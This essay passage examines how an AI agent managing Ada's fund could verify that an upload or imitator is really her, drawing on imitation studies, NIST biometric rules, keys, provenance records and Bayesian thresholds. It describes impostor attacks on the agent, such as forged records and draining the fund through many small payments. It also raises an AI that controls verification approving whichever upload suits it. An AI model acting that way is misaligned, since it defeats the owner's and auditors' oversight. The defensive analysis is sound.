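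How well an imitation does also depends on who judges it. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed people a volunteer's real replies mixed with imitations from a small language model. Seven acquaintances ranked the real replies first more often than any one imitation, but five strangers preferred some of the imitations to the real replies. In *IMPersona* (2025), the best imitator passed as the person 44% of the time when the judges knew that person, and even family members could be fooled. The best imitator that used prompting without further training passed 25% of the time.

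### Faces, fingerprints and unbroken observation

When a service compares an applicant's face with the one on file, NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 and one false rejection in 100. The system must also accept fewer than 7% of attempts to fool it with something like a mask or a photograph. For logging in, NIST sets the same limit on false matches, but there the limit covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who do nothing to resemble the account holder. It also recommends a false rejection rate below 5% for logins.

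A face match is much weaker evidence against a disguised impostor than against a stranger who has made no effort. Suppose Ada's AI starts from even odds that it is dealing with her and uses a face matcher that barely meets the standard for applicants. If the only alternative is the stranger, a match gives odds of 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900 to 1. If the alternative is someone whose disguise works 7% of the time, the odds are 0.99/0.07, or about 14 to 1, and the AI should be only 93% confident. Faces and fingerprints also aren't secret, so NIST allows biometrics for logging in only together with a physical device, and it prohibits voice comparison entirely.

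An attacker can also feed forged video straight into the connection between the camera and the computer that checks it. NIST requires services to look for such video but concedes that its measures won't stop every attack. If Ada's upload appeared on a video call with her face, the video would be synthetic too, so a deepfake detector ought to reject it even if the upload really is Ada.

A fingerprint match supports physical continuity only if we assume the finger has stayed on one living body. Williams's investigator, who follows a billiard ball from the start of the game, has more direct evidence of continuity. If Ada's AI had kept her body in view the whole time, it could tell her from the duplicate in the other box, whose fingerprints match equally well. But few people would accept a camera that never switched off, and any gap would leave time for a swap.

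Uploading removes all of this evidence, which makes physical criteria easy to apply to an upload. The AI can tell without precise measurement that a program in a laboratory is not the organism or brain it used to observe. Physical criteria would be much harder to apply to a brain that surgeons had replaced piece by piece.

### Friends, institutions and keys

Some people cannot prove who they are in the usual way, for example because they have lost their documents. NIST encourages services to let references vouch for them, provided the service checks each reference's own identity at least as strictly. Ada's sister could vouch for the upload in the same way. Results from *Individual Turing Test* suggest that she would judge its messages better than a bank clerk could.

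But closeness can also help an impostor. In the all-human rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, the questioners in the closest group of friends were wrong every time, while those in the next two closest groups were right every time. There were only ten groups, so this may be chance, but someone who knows Ada well enough to recognise her may also be able to imitate her. A friend's support is also weak evidence if she accepts the upload only because the AI already obeys it.

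Institutions would probably reject the upload after destructive uploading. NIST requires services to check death records whenever they establish someone's identity, partly to stop relatives and close associates from exploiting the dead. If Ada was legally dead, her upload would fail this check, however accurate the upload was. The check would be working as intended, but it wasn't designed to decide whether people survive uploading.

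A cryptographic key lets its holder sign a message so that others can verify the signature but can't forge it. In NIST's terms, the signature proves possession and control of the key. Some keys can move between devices, while others never leave the hardware that created them. After a nondestructive scan, Ada and her upload would both know her passwords, but only Ada would have the security key in her handbag. After destructive uploading, whoever picked up the bag would have the security key. If the upload had its own key stored in ordinary software, anyone who copied the upload would also copy the key.

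Holding a key can give someone authority if people agree that it does. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of corporation that humans would own and AI systems would run. An action would legally count as the corporation's only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate, whichever program presented it. Ada could similarly tell her AI to obey anyone who signs with the fund's key. This rule would be simple to apply, but it would also require the AI to obey a thief who had the key.

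### What a provenance record tests

NIST describes signed attestations, which a service can use to check where a security device came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. A laboratory could produce similar records for an upload. To connect a message with Ada's brain, the records would have to cover every step between the two.

1. Before the scan, technicians confirm by biometrics that the woman on the table is Ada.
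2. The scanner signs a short code calculated from the data file, so that any later change to the file is detectable.
3. Independent testers check that the emulation reproduces what Ada's brain did.
4. The computer running the upload signs a statement that it started from that file, and logs later changes.
5. The upload signs its messages with a key tied to that computer.

A forger needs only one weak step between the scan and the running upload. Even an honest record of Ada's scan is useless if someone can attach it to a chatbot. A complete record would show only where this upload came from. To learn whether other copies were running, the AI would need a register of every use of the file, which would miss any copy a thief ran without recording it.

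The first two steps alone test physical causation. They establish that a process involving Ada's brain produced the file, but a badly blurred scan could have a perfect record and contain none of her memories. The third step adds a psychological test. If the whole record is sound, it is strong evidence of psychological continuity with a reliable cause. An exact duplicate that arose by chance would pass any interview but could not have such a record.

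The type of causal link matters as well. A chatbot trained on Ada's e-mails also has its opinions partly because she had them, so the record has to show that the upload's memories come from the structures in her brain that stored them.

One thing can physically cause another without being physically continuous with it. Ada's face causes a photograph of her, for example, but does not move into the photograph. For theorists who think that she is an organism or a brain, a reliable record of the scan is evidence that the upload is not Ada, because it shows that her brain stayed where it was or that the scanner destroyed it. Unger's followers would agree, since they require continuity to have its normal cause. Philosophers could therefore all accept the AI's record and still disagree about whether Ada survived as the upload or died.

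### Combining two tests

Suppose that after Ada's destructive uploading, the AI thinks it equally likely that a message comes from a true emulation or from an imitation. It conducts an interview that true emulations pass 99% of the time and imitations pass 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the sender passes, the probability that it is a true emulation is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55.

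The AI has learned very little, because imitations nearly always pass too. It then looks for a provenance record, which it would find for 95% of true emulations and 1% of imitations. If the two tests are independent, it can multiply their ratios:

(0.99 / 0.80) × (0.95 / 0.01) ≈ 118.

Odds of 118 to 1 are a probability of about 99%, and nearly all of the gain comes from the record.

The two tests are independent if an imitation that passes the interview is no more likely than any other imitation to have a forged record. A skilled criminal might manage both, but that would hardly change the result with these numbers. Only 1% of imitations have a record, so at most 1% could pass both tests, while at least 94% of true emulations must pass both. The odds in favor of a true emulation are therefore no worse than 94 to 1, which is still about 99%. Independence matters much more if the AI repeats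 the interview. Ten independent passes would raise its confidence from 50% to 89%, but an imitation good enough to pass once would probably keep passing.

The result is more sensitive to the rate of forgery. If 20% of imitations had a convincing record instead of 1%, the AI's confidence that the claimant was a true emulation would be about 85%. The starting odds also matter, because imitations are easy to make and could outnumber true emulations. If only one claim in a hundred came from a true emulation, the AI would be about 54% confident in a claimant that passed both tests. No human emulations exist today, so an AI should reject any such claim, however good the record looks.

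### What the tests leave open

The 99% is the AI's confidence that the sender is an accurate emulation made from Ada's brain. Whether the sender is Ada also depends on the criterion. Suppose the AI has 60% credence in a version of psychological continuity that allows uploads, and thinks that the upload has no claim to be Ada on any other view. Then

P(the upload is Ada) = 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0 ≈ 0.59.

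A flawless record and a thousand interviews could raise the AI's confidence that Ada survived only to 60%. The AI might take its credence in the criterion from Ada, its designers or surveys in which philosophers disagree, but it could not get that credence from laboratory evidence. In the duplicating machine case, the technicians know which of the two women is the original even though the women don't, but after destructive uploading technicians have no comparable fact to reveal.

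The AI still has to act. Let p be its confidence that the sender is Ada, B the benefit of obeying if she is, and H the harm of obeying if she is not, both compared with refusing. Obeying has a positive expected value if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that p must be greater than

H / (H + B).

Suppose the sender asks for a copy of the fund's published grant rules. A mistake would do little harm, so let H be 1 and B be 4. The threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and the AI should send the rules. If the sender asks it to close the fund and give away all its money, let H be 9 and B be 1. The threshold is then 90%, and the AI should refuse. More tests of the upload wouldn't help, since they can't raise the AI's confidence that the sender is its principal above 60%. To reach 90%, it would need about 91% credence in the psychological criterion.

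Making the request less dangerous would often be better. If the AI could hold the money for a month so that a court had time to object, H might fall from 9 to 1. With the same benefit, the threshold would be 50%, so 59% would be enough. Similarly, Wellyanto and colleagues suggest letting AI systems that imitate their users act alone on low-stakes tasks but requiring explicit human approval for financial commitments and legally binding decisions. They add that prompts can't enforce these limits reliably, so separate controls have to block the forbidden actions.

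If the AI applies a threshold to each request separately, an impostor could empty the fund through hundreds of small payments. The AI's mistakes would not average out either, because if uploads are not the people they came from, it would be wrong every time it obeyed this upload. It should therefore estimate the harm of the whole series of payments before it approves the next.

### Ease of checking as a reason

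Choosing the criterion that the AI can check most easily is a mistake if the aim is to find out who Ada is. Fingerprints, for example, are easy to check but are only evidence of identity. NIST observes that security methods usually become weaker as threats evolve. If passing the best available test were what made someone Ada, advances in forgery could change who she was.

Ease of checking is a better reason when people are choosing a rule for authority. The law sets a voting age because officials can check a birth certificate much more easily than maturity. The rule treats some mature teenagers unfairly, but it is predictable and hard for officials to abuse. Similarly, a rule about keys or provenance would let an auditor confirm that Ada's AI had obeyed the right party, which nobody could do if the rule were "obey whoever is really Ada".

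The rule must still serve the reasons for deferring to Ada. An AI could easily check whether a message arrived on a Tuesday, but the day has no bearing on who should have authority. A rule about age works because most people become more mature as they grow up, and because they can't easily change their date of birth. Holding a key is a similarly good sign of Ada's authority only while she keeps the key safe and nobody can force her to use it. Ease of checking should therefore help decide between rules that already have other merits.

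Who does the checking also matters. If the AI ran the only computer that could verify provenance, it could approve whichever upload suited it. Friends and outside auditors may be slower and less accurate, but they would be harder for the AI to control.

### Asking Ada beforehand

The AI could avoid much of this difficulty by asking Ada before the scan whom it should obey afterwards. She could appoint, in writing, the upload made on a certain day at a certain laboratory, and register a key for it to use. The AI would then only need to check whether the sender was that upload, and its 60% credence in a theory of identity would no longer limit its confidence. With a good provenance record, it could be about 99% confident that it was dealing with the right party. That is enough even for the request with the 90% threshold, provided her appointment covered that request.

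The AI has to ask the right question, though. If it asks "Should I obey you after the scan?", Ada will say yes, and it still won't know whether the upload is the "you" in its question. She might also appoint the upload only because she expects to wake up as it. If she is wrong, the appointment rests on a mistake, like a gift to a stranger whom the giver takes for her son. The AI could instead ask, "Would you want me to obey the upload even if it turned out to be someone else?" If she clearly says yes, the dispute about identity would no longer matter for the fund. If she says no, the AI would at least learn that her permission depends on something it can't find out.

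Ada also cannot foresee every case. A thief may copy her without warning, or the laboratory may have to run an old file. She may name one upload and leave two running. If she survives the scan and changes her mind, the AI will need instructions on whether either she or the upload can dismiss the other. Her written instructions could cover these cases if someone thought of them, but the AI has a conflict of interest in suggesting them. An independent adviser should help Ada write them, and she should sign them while nobody disputes that she is Ada.
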